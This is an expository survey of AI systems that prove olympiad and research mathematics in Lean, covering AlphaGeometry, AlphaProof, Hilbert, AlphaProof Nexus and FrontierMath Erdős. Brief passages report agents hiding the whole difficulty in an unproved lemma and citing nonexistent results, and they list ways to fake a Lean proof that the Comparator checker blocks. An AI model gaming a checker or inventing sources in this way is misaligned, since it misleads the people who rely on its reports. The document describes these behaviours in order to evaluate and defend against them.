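AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, uses a symbolic engine for nearly all of the proof. One half of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one" until nothing new appears. The other half writes known equalities between angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them by elimination to find further equalities. Taking logarithms makes the ratio equations linear, so $AB/CD = EF/GH$ becomes $\log AB - \log CD = \log EF - \log GH$. The two halves alternate until neither finds anything more, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

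If the engine stops without reaching the conclusion, a language model proposes a new point and the engine starts again. The model has 151 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle $ABC$ in which $AB = AC$. The task is to prove that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. The engine finds no proof from the three given points, so the model proposes adding the midpoint of $BC$.

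| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $AB = AC$ | Given |
| $D$ is the midpoint of $BC$ | Language model |
| $BD = DC$, and $B$, $D$, $C$ lie on one line | Engine, from the definition of a midpoint |
| $\angle ABD = \angle DCA$ | Engine, because triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ have three equal sides |
| $\angle ABC = \angle BCA$ | Engine, because $D$ lies on $BC$ |

A proof that goes back to Pappus needs no new point because it compares triangle $ABC$ with its mirror image, $ACB$. Whether a theorem requires an auxiliary point therefore depends partly on the engine's rules, and a model that proposes points has to learn what its engine can do with them.

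### A hundred million theorems without human proofs

Hardly any olympiad geometry existed in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data. They produced nearly a billion random diagrams and had the engine deduce whatever it could from each. For every conclusion, a program traced the proof back to the smallest set of assumptions it needed.

The program identified the auxiliary points by comparing each proof with its conclusion. Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle with $AB = AC$ and the midpoint $D$ of $BC$, and the engine deduces that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. The proof uses $D$, but the conclusion can be stated without it, so the program deletes $D$ from the problem and adds "construct the midpoint $D$" to the solution. This produces a worked example of an inventive step from a point that was in the diagram from the start.

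Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained auxiliary points. None was a problem from the test. The model trained first on the full set and then on the 9 million.

The test consisted of 30 problems set since 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average for a gold medallist on these problems. Its symbolic engine solved 14 alone and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. The full system solved 21 without the first stage of training, on proofs that mostly consist of pure deduction, and 23 without the second stage. It also solved 21 with a fifth of the training data, or when the search kept only 8 candidate constructions at a time instead of 512. No single ingredient was decisive, and every reduced version still solved more problems than the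 engine with hand-written rules.

Plane geometry suits this design unusually well. A diagram has finitely many points, so an engine can deduce everything that follows from its rules, whereas in Lean there are always more lemmas to apply. A random construction always gives a consistent problem. The program can also measure the drawing, so it can quickly detect false statements. Trinh and colleagues list what another field would need: formal definitions of its objects, a generator of random assumptions, a symbolic engine and a way of tracing conclusions back to their assumptions. They say that in combinatorics even the definitions were at an early stage.

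The design covers only part even of geometry. The 30 problems are the 75% of eligible olympiad problems that the system's language could express. The language could not express geometric inequalities, for example, and combinatorial geometry problems were not counted as eligible.

### Random points match the network

In principle, these problems can be solved without a neural network. Tarski's method decides the whole theory, and Wu Wenjun's algebraic method, which turns a diagram into polynomial equations, is guaranteed to decide all 30 test problems given enough time and memory. Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved ten of them within 48 hours. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) found the method considerably stronger than that, and between them, Wu's method and AlphaGeometry solved 27 of the problems.

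Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a more damaging comparison in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They rewrote the engine to run about 20 times faster and solved 25 problems by adding points at random. They then solved 28 by measuring the diagram and preferring points with some coincidental property, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle. Neither method used a neural network.

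| Method | Solved, out of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing proofs in prose | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for points | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Faster engine, with random points | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
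| Faster engine, with points chosen by measurement | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

The comparison doesn't isolate the network's effect, because the new engine is also slightly more capable. But it weakens the natural interpretation of AlphaGeometry's result, that the network supplied an insight which search could not. If a run of the engine takes two seconds, a program can try thousands of bad guesses before finding a useful one.

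Choosing points well matters more on hard problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. Of the 71 rated from 4 up to 5, a search using random points solved 18, and one using measured points solved 36 with the same number of attempts. So guidance helps, although on this evidence it need not be learned. AlphaGeometry solved 13 of the 71, but with a much narrower search than in its original experiments.

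Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong. Its ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line, which no earlier step establishes. They therefore count 24 solutions, and they suspect a programming mistake. The language model can't have caused the error, because it only proposes points. AlphaGeometry's engine is a large program that both finds and certifies each step. Unlike Lean, it has no small kernel to check the results, so a bug in the engine can introduce an error into a proof.

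DeepMind's successor system improved every part of AlphaGeometry. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the formal language to cover 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. They cut the symbolic engine's average running time on 25 hard problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. They also ran several searches with different strategies in parallel, sharing the facts each one proved. The proportion of the 2000 to 2024 problems solved rose from 54% to 84%.

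One addition is a trick that human contestants use. Suppose lines $a$ and $b$ meet at $X$, and we want to show that $X$ lies on a circle $\omega$. It can be easier to construct a point $X'$ where $a$ meets $\omega$, prove that $X'$ lies on $b$, and conclude that $X$ and $X'$ are the same point. The original engine couldn't do this, because it did not allow two names for one point.

Two other systems help show what the learned part contributes. TongGeometry, described in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30 problems. Its value function improved the result by 7.1% over a policy alone, or about two problems, which were also the two hardest. InternGeometry, described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a large general language model to direct the engine.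 It solved 44 of 50 olympiad problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, with only 13,000 training examples. The general model apparently already had much of the skill that AlphaGeometry had to learn from millions of synthetic theorems.

### AlphaProof turns Lean into a game

AlphaProof applies learned guidance to mathematics beyond geometry, using Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero. It treats proving a theorem as a game in which the position is the current goal, a move is a tactic, and the program wins when Lean accepts the proof. A network with three billion parameters supplies both policy and value. The network trained first on general text and code, then on 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics from Mathlib, which taught it how people write Lean.

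A game-playing program can generate its own practice by playing against itself, but a prover needs statements to prove. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean. It turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Many of the translations are inaccurate, but this hardly matters for training because AlphaProof can still practice on a mistranslated problem. The resulting statement may be false, and in half of its training attempts AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement it is given.

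Each success is used to train both the policy and the value function, which learns to estimate how far each goal was from the end. Under the settings published by Hubert and colleagues, the program spends less effort on theorems it proves reliably and more on those it proves only some of the time. The search starts with 250 rounds per theorem, and each failure raises that number by 17% until it reaches the limit of 16,000 after 27 failures.

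One of its proofs shows how the work divides. A problem from 2020 has four numbers $a \geq b \geq c \geq d > 0$ with sum 1 and asks for a proof that

$$(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1.$$

AlphaProof's solution first applies the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, which gives $a^a b^b c^c d^d \leq a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2$ and removes the variables from the exponents. It then calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and searches for a combination that proves the goal, with the cubes of $a-b$, $b-c$, $c-d$ and $1-a$ as hints. The network supplied the inequality and the hints, with the hints playing the same role as the midpoint $D$ in the triangle, and an ordinary symbolic procedure did the algebra.

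### Training on variants of a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test. Every ordinary attempt at such a problem may fail, which leaves reinforcement learning with no successful proof to learn from. In test-time reinforcement learning, the system generates millions of variants of the problem and trains a separate copy of the network on them. For the theorem about even numbers, the variants might include the sum of three even numbers, the sum of two odd numbers, or the special case $a = b$. Some variants are easy enough to prove, and each proof shifts the network towards the techniques that the original problem needs.

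Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved past olympiad problems at different levels of computing. A TPU is Google's chip for neural networks.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search only, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| With test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
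| With test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Test-time training used a hundred times more computing than the longest plain search, so these figures can't fully separate the two effects. In algebra, 360 times more plain search added 8 percentage points, while a further hundredfold increase in computing, with test-time training, added 15, so the training probably helped in a way that extra search would not have. In number theory, plain search gained more. Results in combinatorics stayed low with either method.

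### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024 DeepMind ran AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on the six problems of that year's IMO. Together the systems solved four problems completely and scored 28 of 42 points, the top of the silver range, as the company announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Gold began at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

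| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Not solved |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2, in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |

The conditions differed from those of the contest. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the official rules.

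Four of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Lean can't check a proof until someone states the answer. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, an ordinary language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them every time. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates.

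Problem 2 is to find all positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n + b$ and $b^n + a$ has the same value $g$ for all large $n$. The only solution is $a = b = 1$. The proof depends on the number $m = ab + 1$, which doesn't appear in the problem. Since $m$ shares no factor with $a$ or $b$, there is a $k$ for which $a^k$ and $b^k$ both leave remainder 1 on division by $m$. If $n$ is one less than a multiple of $k$, then $a(a^n + b) = a^{n+1} + ab$ leaves the same remainder as $1 + ab$, which is zero. So $m$ divides $a^n + b$ and, by symmetry, $b^n + a$, and therefore divides $g$. If $n$ is a multiple of $k$, the two numbers leave the same remainders as $1 + b$ and $1 + a$, so $m$ divides both of these. But $ab + 1$ can divide $b + 1$ only if $a = 1$, and it can divide $a + 1$ only if $b = 1$.

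AlphaProof found this argument. Lemmata, in the problem-by-problem analysis *alphaproof and the imo*, considers its proof close to the nicest of the official solutions. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, which concerns functions that satisfy one of two equations for every pair of numbers. A person would first establish general properties of such functions, for instance that they never take the same value twice, but AlphaProof repeatedly substituted particular expressions and worked through a very long list of cases. Lemmata calls this about as "low" a road as a solution could take, and suspects that rewarding only success encourages it. That is plausible, since a checker accepts any correct proof, whether it is ugly or illuminating.

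AlphaProof's failures in combinatorics probably began with the formal language. In Problem 5, a snail must cross a grid with hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough. Stating this in Lean requires defining a strategy as a function from everything the snail has learnt so far to its next path. DeepMind's team reportedly needed more than a day to write the statement. The right answer was among the candidates, but AlphaProof could not prove it. For Problem 3, about a sequence that counts its own entries, people usually invent a diagram to keep track of the information. Neither problem resembles the functional equation of Problem 6, where one can always make another substitution and see what follows.

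When the full paper appeared in November 2025, outside experts praised the guarantee of correctness but worried about the resources required. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras said that formalisation takes expert labour and that the computing needs make the work hard to reproduce. He also saw no sign that such systems would reach research mathematics in the short or even the medium term. That forecast proved wrong within a year, mostly because of other kinds of system. DeepMind itself had already entered the 2025 olympiad with a Gemini model that wrote its proofs in prose.

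### What a small copy of AlphaProof reveals

DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's code nor its training data. Kripner and Straka, at Charles University in Prague, built NanoProof, an open and much smaller version of the design. It uses the same and-or tree search, with a network of one billion parameters and about 97,000 translated statements, compared with AlphaProof's 80 million. NanoProof proves 50.8% of the problems in the test half of MiniF2F, a standard set of 488 school and olympiad problems.

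The NanoProof paper estimates that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computing as NanoProof. AlphaProof's translations took 100,000 TPU-days and its main training took 80,000. Test-time training at 500 TPU-days a problem would add 122,000 for the 244 test problems. NanoProof skips test-time training and uses existing translations. It is far below olympiad level, but it outperforms HyperTree Proof Search on this test with roughly a ninetieth of the computing. The basic loop of search, checking and retraining evidently works without a giant company's resources, and most of AlphaProof's computing went into progressing from school problems to the hardest ones.

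NanoProof gives limited evidence about which parts of its design matter. Kripner and Straka had the resources to switch off only one component, which forces the policy to vary the beginning of each tactic. Without it, the policy often proposed the same tactic several times, leaving fewer distinct tactics to choose from at 32% of goals. The component raised the success rate by 2 percentage points when the search was short. Kripner and Straka also discard tactics that lead back to an earlier goal, 18% of the otherwise valid ones, but they did not measure how much this helps or test the value function separately. The BFS-Prover paper argues that a large pretrained policy can do better with a simple search and no value function.

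NanoProof also found a flaw in its checker. It tested tactics one at a time with an interactive tool that at first did not pass each step to Lean's kernel, and the tool accepted 12 of the system's false proofs. One "proved" that a certain number equals 47/24 by an argument that Lean rejects. Kripner and Straka repaired the tool and now run every finished proof through Lean separately. The flaw resembles the one in AlphaGeometry's engine, but NanoProof had an independent kernel that could expose it.

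Language models that write a whole proof as text have overtaken step-by-step search on this test. Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 88.1% of the problems and Seed-Prover 99.6%. Both start from large pretrained models, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better with the same amount of computing. Kripner and Straka consider that question open, and think the strongest provers may combine both methods.

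## Language models that write Lean proofs and revise them from the checker's errors

A step-by-step search picks each tactic based on the current goal, without writing a plan for the whole proof. By 2025 general-purpose language models were good at writing such plans but bad at writing Lean. *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The general-purpose models could solve about 83% of the problems in prose, as judged by human graders, while the best public models trained to write Lean could prove only 13%.

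A design that combines the two skills has since become common. A language model first works out a proof in prose. It then writes a sketch, a Lean file that states the main steps and has `sorry` in place of their proofs. If Lean accepts the sketch, the steps imply the theorem, and only the steps still need proofs. The model tries to prove each step, compiles the file, and revises its attempt using the error messages.

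### One round on a small lemma

Multiply the two neighbours of a positive whole number, add 1, and the result is a square. For 5, for example, $4 \times 6 + 1 = 25$. The prose proof takes one line: $(n-1)(n+1) = n^2 - 1$, and adding 1 gives $n^2$. A sketch in Lean might look like this:

```lean
theorem near_square (n : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ n) :
    ∃ k : ℕ, (n - 1) * (n + 1) + 1 = k ^ 2 := by
  have key : (n - 1) * (n + 1) + 1 = n ^ 2 := by
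    sorry
  exact ⟨n, key⟩
```

The `have` line states an intermediate result called `key`, and the last line derives the theorem from it. Lean accepts this sketch.

Since the prose proof is plain algebra, the model replaces `sorry` with `ring`. Lean rejects this. It reports an unsolved goal and prints what is left of the equation, which still contains `n - 1`. That term is the problem. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and $0 - 1$ is 0. For $n = 0$ the left side of `key` is therefore 1 and the right side is 0. The assumption `h` excludes this case, but `ring` makes no use of assumptions. The repair is to use `h` to get rid of the subtraction first:

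```lean
  have key : (n - 1) * (n + 1) + 1 = n ^ 2 := by
    obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ : ∃ m, n = m + 1 := ⟨n - 1, by omega⟩
    rw [Nat.add_sub_cancel]
    ring
```

The first new line writes $n$ as $m + 1$. The tactic `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic with whole numbers, justifies this step from `h`. The second line simplifies $m + 1 - 1$ to $m$. The goal is now $m(m + 1 + 1) + 1 = (m+1)^2$, which holds for every $m$, and `ring` proves it.

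The prose proof was correct, but it relied on ordinary subtraction, and the error message showed where Lean's subtraction differs. Without that message, the model would have had to guess why the Lean version failed.

### Hilbert, a system that splits its own subgoals

For harder theorems, some of the gaps are themselves too hard to fill. The Hilbert system, from Apple and UC San Diego, deals with this by sketching a proof of the gap, then of any gaps in that sketch, and so on. It has four components:

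- a reasoner, the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5, which writes prose proofs and sketches
- a prover, a smaller model trained to write Lean
- a verifier, which runs Lean
- a retriever, which searches Mathlib for theorems whose descriptions are close in meaning to a query.

The prover first makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If they all fail, the reasoner looks up relevant theorems, writes a detailed prose proof and turns it into a sketch. It then rewrites each gap in the sketch as a separate theorem. Lean checks that the original theorem follows from these smaller ones before the system tries to prove them.

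The prover gets four attempts at each smaller theorem. If they all fail, the reasoner judges whether the statement is true. Often it is false, because a statement can lose an assumption when the system extracts it from the sketch. For example, `key` in the sketch above would be false without the assumption $1 \leq n$. Varambally and colleagues list missing assumptions and cut-off subtraction among the common faults at this stage. If the reasoner finds a fault, the system writes a new sketch. If the statement looks correct, the reasoner tries to write a short proof itself, revising it from Lean's errors up to six times per attempt. It abandons an incorrect proof that grows beyond 30 lines, because that length suggests the statement needs splitting. The system repeats the same procedure on whatever remains unproved, down to a fixed depth.

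On the test half of MiniF2F, the set of school and olympiad problems, the combination did much better than its parts:

| System | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 16,384 | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B alone | 4 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B alone | 8,192 | 75.0% |
| Hilbert with this prover and Gemini 2.5 Pro | One recursive run | 98.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone | 4 | 74.6% |
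| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone | 8,192 | 92.2% |
| Hilbert with this prover and Gemini 2.5 Pro | One recursive run | 99.2% |

Varambally and colleagues compare Hilbert with four attempts by the prover alone. This exaggerates the gain, because one run of Hilbert can call its models far more than four times. A comparison with 8,192 attempts by the prover is fairer, and the gain is still 23 points for the weaker prover and 7 for the stronger one.

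The choice of prover hardly affected the final score. The two provers were 13 points apart on their own but less than one point apart inside Hilbert. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the score more, by between 1.7 and 4.5 points. So the general model probably mattered more than the prover, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences.

On PutnamBench, which is harder, Hilbert proved 462 of the 660 problems (70%), closing most of the gap between proofs in prose and proofs in Lean.

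Other systems of 2025 combined the same methods differently. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on proofs assembled from smaller ones. A large general model split theorems into subgoals, and a small prover solved them. The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves 88.9% of the MiniF2F problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proves lemmas first and reuses them as it revises the main proof. It reached 50.4% on PutnamBench. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, kept a tree search for writing Lean and added a separate geometry engine and a model that drafts lemmas in prose and formalises them. It proved five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad.

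### Training on Lean's verdicts

The provers in these systems owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with Lean as the judge. In the common method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of proofs for one theorem. Each proof $i$ gets the usual reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and training then uses the reward relative to the group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

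where std is the standard deviation. If 7 of 100 attempts pass, each successful proof gets about $+3.6$ and each failed one about $-0.27$, so training also pushes the model away from its failed proofs.

Every token in a proof gets the same number. A failed proof with nineteen good lines and one bad line therefore counts against all twenty. Lean's output contains more information than this, because it shows where the errors are. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use it to score individual tactics. If the first error in a proof occurs at tactic $j$, tactic $k$ gets the score

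$$\varphi_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof passes,} \\ d_1 & \text{if it fails and } k < j, \\ d_2 & \text{if it fails and } k \geq j, \end{cases}$$

with a lower score for $d_2$ than for $d_1$. They subtract the group's average success rate from this score and add the result to $A_i$ at the first token of each tactic. Everything after the first error counts as wrong, even if Lean has no objection to it. In the failed version of the lemma above, the final line `exact ⟨n, key⟩` is fine, but it would get $d_2$ because it comes after `ring`. Kim and Yun's reason is that a language model writes from left to right, so whatever follows an error builds on something invalid.

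The finer scores also help when every attempt fails and the whole-proof rewards are all zero, because the lines before the error still score differently from those after it.

The measured gains are small. With 64 attempts per problem, one model with seven billion parameters rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F but slipped from 19.1% to 19.0% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. Another model gained 0.6 points on MiniF2F and 0.8 on ProofNet. These figures compare the models before and after the extra training, so they don't isolate the effect of the finer reward, though Kim and Yun report that it beat whole-proof rewards in most settings. One likely reason for the small gains is that legal but useless tactics, such as `use s` in the theorem about even numbers, also earn $d_1$.

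### AlphaProof Nexus on open problems

In May 2026 Google DeepMind tested the loop of writing, checking and revising on problems that, unlike Olympiad and Putnam problems, had no known solutions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents built in a framework called AlphaProof Nexus. Each starts from a Lean file that contains the theorem and a `sorry`, with markers around the parts the agent may change.

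| Agent | Design |
|---|---|
| A | Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently, each revising its own file from Lean's errors |
| B | Agent A, with AlphaProof as a tool for filling gaps |
| C | Agent A, with a shared pool of sketches that a cheaper model ranks |
| D | Agent A with both additions |

Agent A is about as simple as such a system can be. Each copy reasons in prose, edits the file by search and replace, and compiles it after every turn. If the file still contains a `sorry` at the end of a session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.

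AlphaProof can return a proof of a gap, a disproof or nothing. A disproof is useful because it exposes a bad plan early.

The shared pool in agents C and D imitates evolution, in which better candidates have more descendants. This requires a graded measure of quality, but Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares unfinished sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, and uses a formula related to AlphaZero's to choose which sketches to develop.

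Erdős problem 125 is a good example of this work. Let $A$ be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and $B$ the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums $a + b$ have positive lower density, meaning that for some $c > 0$ they make up at least a proportion $c$ of the numbers up to $N$ for every large $N$. Up to $N$ there are roughly $N^{0.63}$ numbers in $A$ and $N^{0.5}$ in $B$, which gives about $N^{1.13}$ pairs. That is more than enough to cover every number up to $N$ if not too many pairs have the same sum, but counting the pairs doesn't show how many do.

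The agent decided that the answer was no, entered `False` in the statement and wrote an outline. AlphaProof proved three supporting bounds in ten minutes but failed on the main lemma. The failed call produced no error message and showed only that the lemma was too hard in one piece, so the language model had to revise the plan rather than fix a line. It split the lemma into parts, including finding powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together and showing that the sums leave large gaps at those scales. After four more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

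Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems that were then available in DeepMind's open collection. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the other 344. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, because the collection includes parts and variants, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. For example, the agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12, which had been open for 56 years, but the problem as a whole is still open.

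The team also applied the agent to 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated these into Lean. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers judged to be correctly stated and previously unproved.

In another experiment, on an optimisation algorithm, the markers let the agent change the step sizes in the statement itself. It found a new step-size schedule and proved that the algorithm converges faster with it than anyone had shown.

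When the agent failed on an Erdős problem, its best sketches often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`. Explicit instructions not to do this made no difference. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model described as results from the literature, but those results did not exist. A referee could miss either flaw in a prose proof, but in Lean the unproved lemma stays visible.

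### What the extra machinery adds to a strong model

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the nine solved statements to the simpler agents. Agent A proved all nine, in most cases for roughly half of what agent D cost. On problems 125 and 138, two of the harder ones, agent D cost between a fifth and half as much as agent A.

The results depended heavily on the language model. AlphaProof failed on all nine when it ran its tree search alone, and so did agent A with smaller versions of Gemini. DeepMind had planned the study around agent D because simple loops were weak on competition problems at the time, but the models improved quickly after that.

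The nine statements were a biased sample because agent D had already solved them. If anything, this favoured D, which makes it more impressive that agent A also solved all nine. But nobody ran A on all 353 statements, and there may be problems that only one of the two designs can solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect D's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

On this evidence, symbolic guidance of the search has become optional for a strong model, but the comparison does not show that such a model can do without symbolic machinery altogether. The comparison varied AlphaProof's search and the pool of sketches, while all four agents used Lean after every turn. The team attributes agent A's success partly to Lean's feedback, though it did not test a version without that feedback.

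Later results mostly agree. Adamczewski and Bloom report that, on the OEIS conjectures, a basic agent did at least as well as one with an offline library of papers or a more elaborate one with helpers and a persistent memory. OpenAI says a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 mathematical results it released in October 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so we can't tell from the release how much a checker helped to find them.

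Building a larger system around a model can still solve a few more problems than the model alone, but at a much higher cost. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), which tests AI systems on research problems and has experts referee their prose answers, gave ten problems to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model alone solved seven for \$36. ProofCouncil, an academic system built on the same model, solved nine for \$1,888, over fifty times as much.

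### FrontierMath Erdős

DeepMind's choice of problems depended on what volunteers and staff had formalised, and many Erdős problems are obscure. FrontierMath Erdős is meant to be a more controlled test. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. His criterion was that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The test consists of 68 conjectures written in Lean.

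An AI system has to prove each conjecture or its negation, so it can succeed even when the conjecture is false. Lean's axioms may be unable to prove or refute a given conjecture, which would make the task impossible, and no one can rule this out in advance. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with \$300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it can use Lean, a computer algebra system and the text of 476,000 mathematics papers.

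Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, then checks the submission. It is strict because there are many ways to make a Lean file falsely appear to prove a conjecture, such as redefining one of the conjecture's terms to make it trivial or switching off the kernel. Comparator requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy. It rejects all axioms except Lean's standard three, which also excludes `sorry`, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

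In the first results, from 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two earlier OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate an expected cost of about \$10,000 per solution, which seems cheap for a theorem of this quality.

Astra also disproved Erdős problem 1, but this didn't count because it cost \$405, which was over the budget. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Both $\{1, 2, 4, 8\}$ and $\{3, 5, 6, 7\}$ have this property, and the second has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with $n$ members is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works for every $n$.

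With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over \$220,000. It solved two of the five in only one of three attempts, so a single run can miss conjectures that the model is able to solve. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them.

The scores also understate mathematical ability because a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while putting it into Lean, especially if the argument cites a theorem that Mathlib lacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane was 18 pages in prose, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive one deep result from scratch.

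Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had known solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release that month. Future models may be trained on these solutions, so a fair comparison will have to exclude any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends.

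## Translating mathematics into Lean and what a checked proof establishes

Most mathematics exists only in prose. Before Lean can check it, someone has to translate the definitions, statements and proofs into Lean, which used to take experts years. In autoformalisation, AI does this translation, and Hales says it became practical in 2026.

Translating a single lemma into Lean is now a modest task for a language model. Translating a research paper is harder because it can contain hundreds of interdependent definitions and lemmas, and a small change to one can break others or alter what they mean without anyone noticing.

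### How LeanMarathon translates a paper

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates whole papers into Lean without human help. The system takes a paper's source text and a list of the theorems to formalise, then divides the work among agents with different roles, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The first agent makes a dependency plan by splitting the paper's argument into lemmas. It writes the lemmas and their shared definitions into a single Lean file, the blueprint. Each lemma has a Lean statement, the same statement in prose, and a prose proof that names the earlier lemmas it uses. A `sorry` takes the place of the Lean proof. The agent tries to divide the argument so that if one statement is wrong, few others have to change.

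A second agent compares the target theorems with their Lean versions, including all assumptions, quantifiers and definitions. It can report problems but cannot edit the file, and proving starts only when it finds no problems. This order saves money because any lemma proved for the wrong theorem is wasted.

Worker agents then try to prove the lemmas whose dependencies are already proved, sometimes 16 or more at a time. Before attempting a proof, a worker compares the Lean statement with the prose and with how later lemmas use it, and checks small cases for a counterexample. It may add helper lemmas, but it can't change the statement it has to prove.

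When a worker reports a defect, a repair agent determines whether the translation departs from the paper or the paper itself has a gap. It then corrects the affected lemmas and puts `sorry` back wherever an old proof no longer compiles. An ordinary program accepts or rejects every change by fixed rules. One rule requires each lemma to contribute to a later result, since unused lemmas suggest that the work has departed from the paper.

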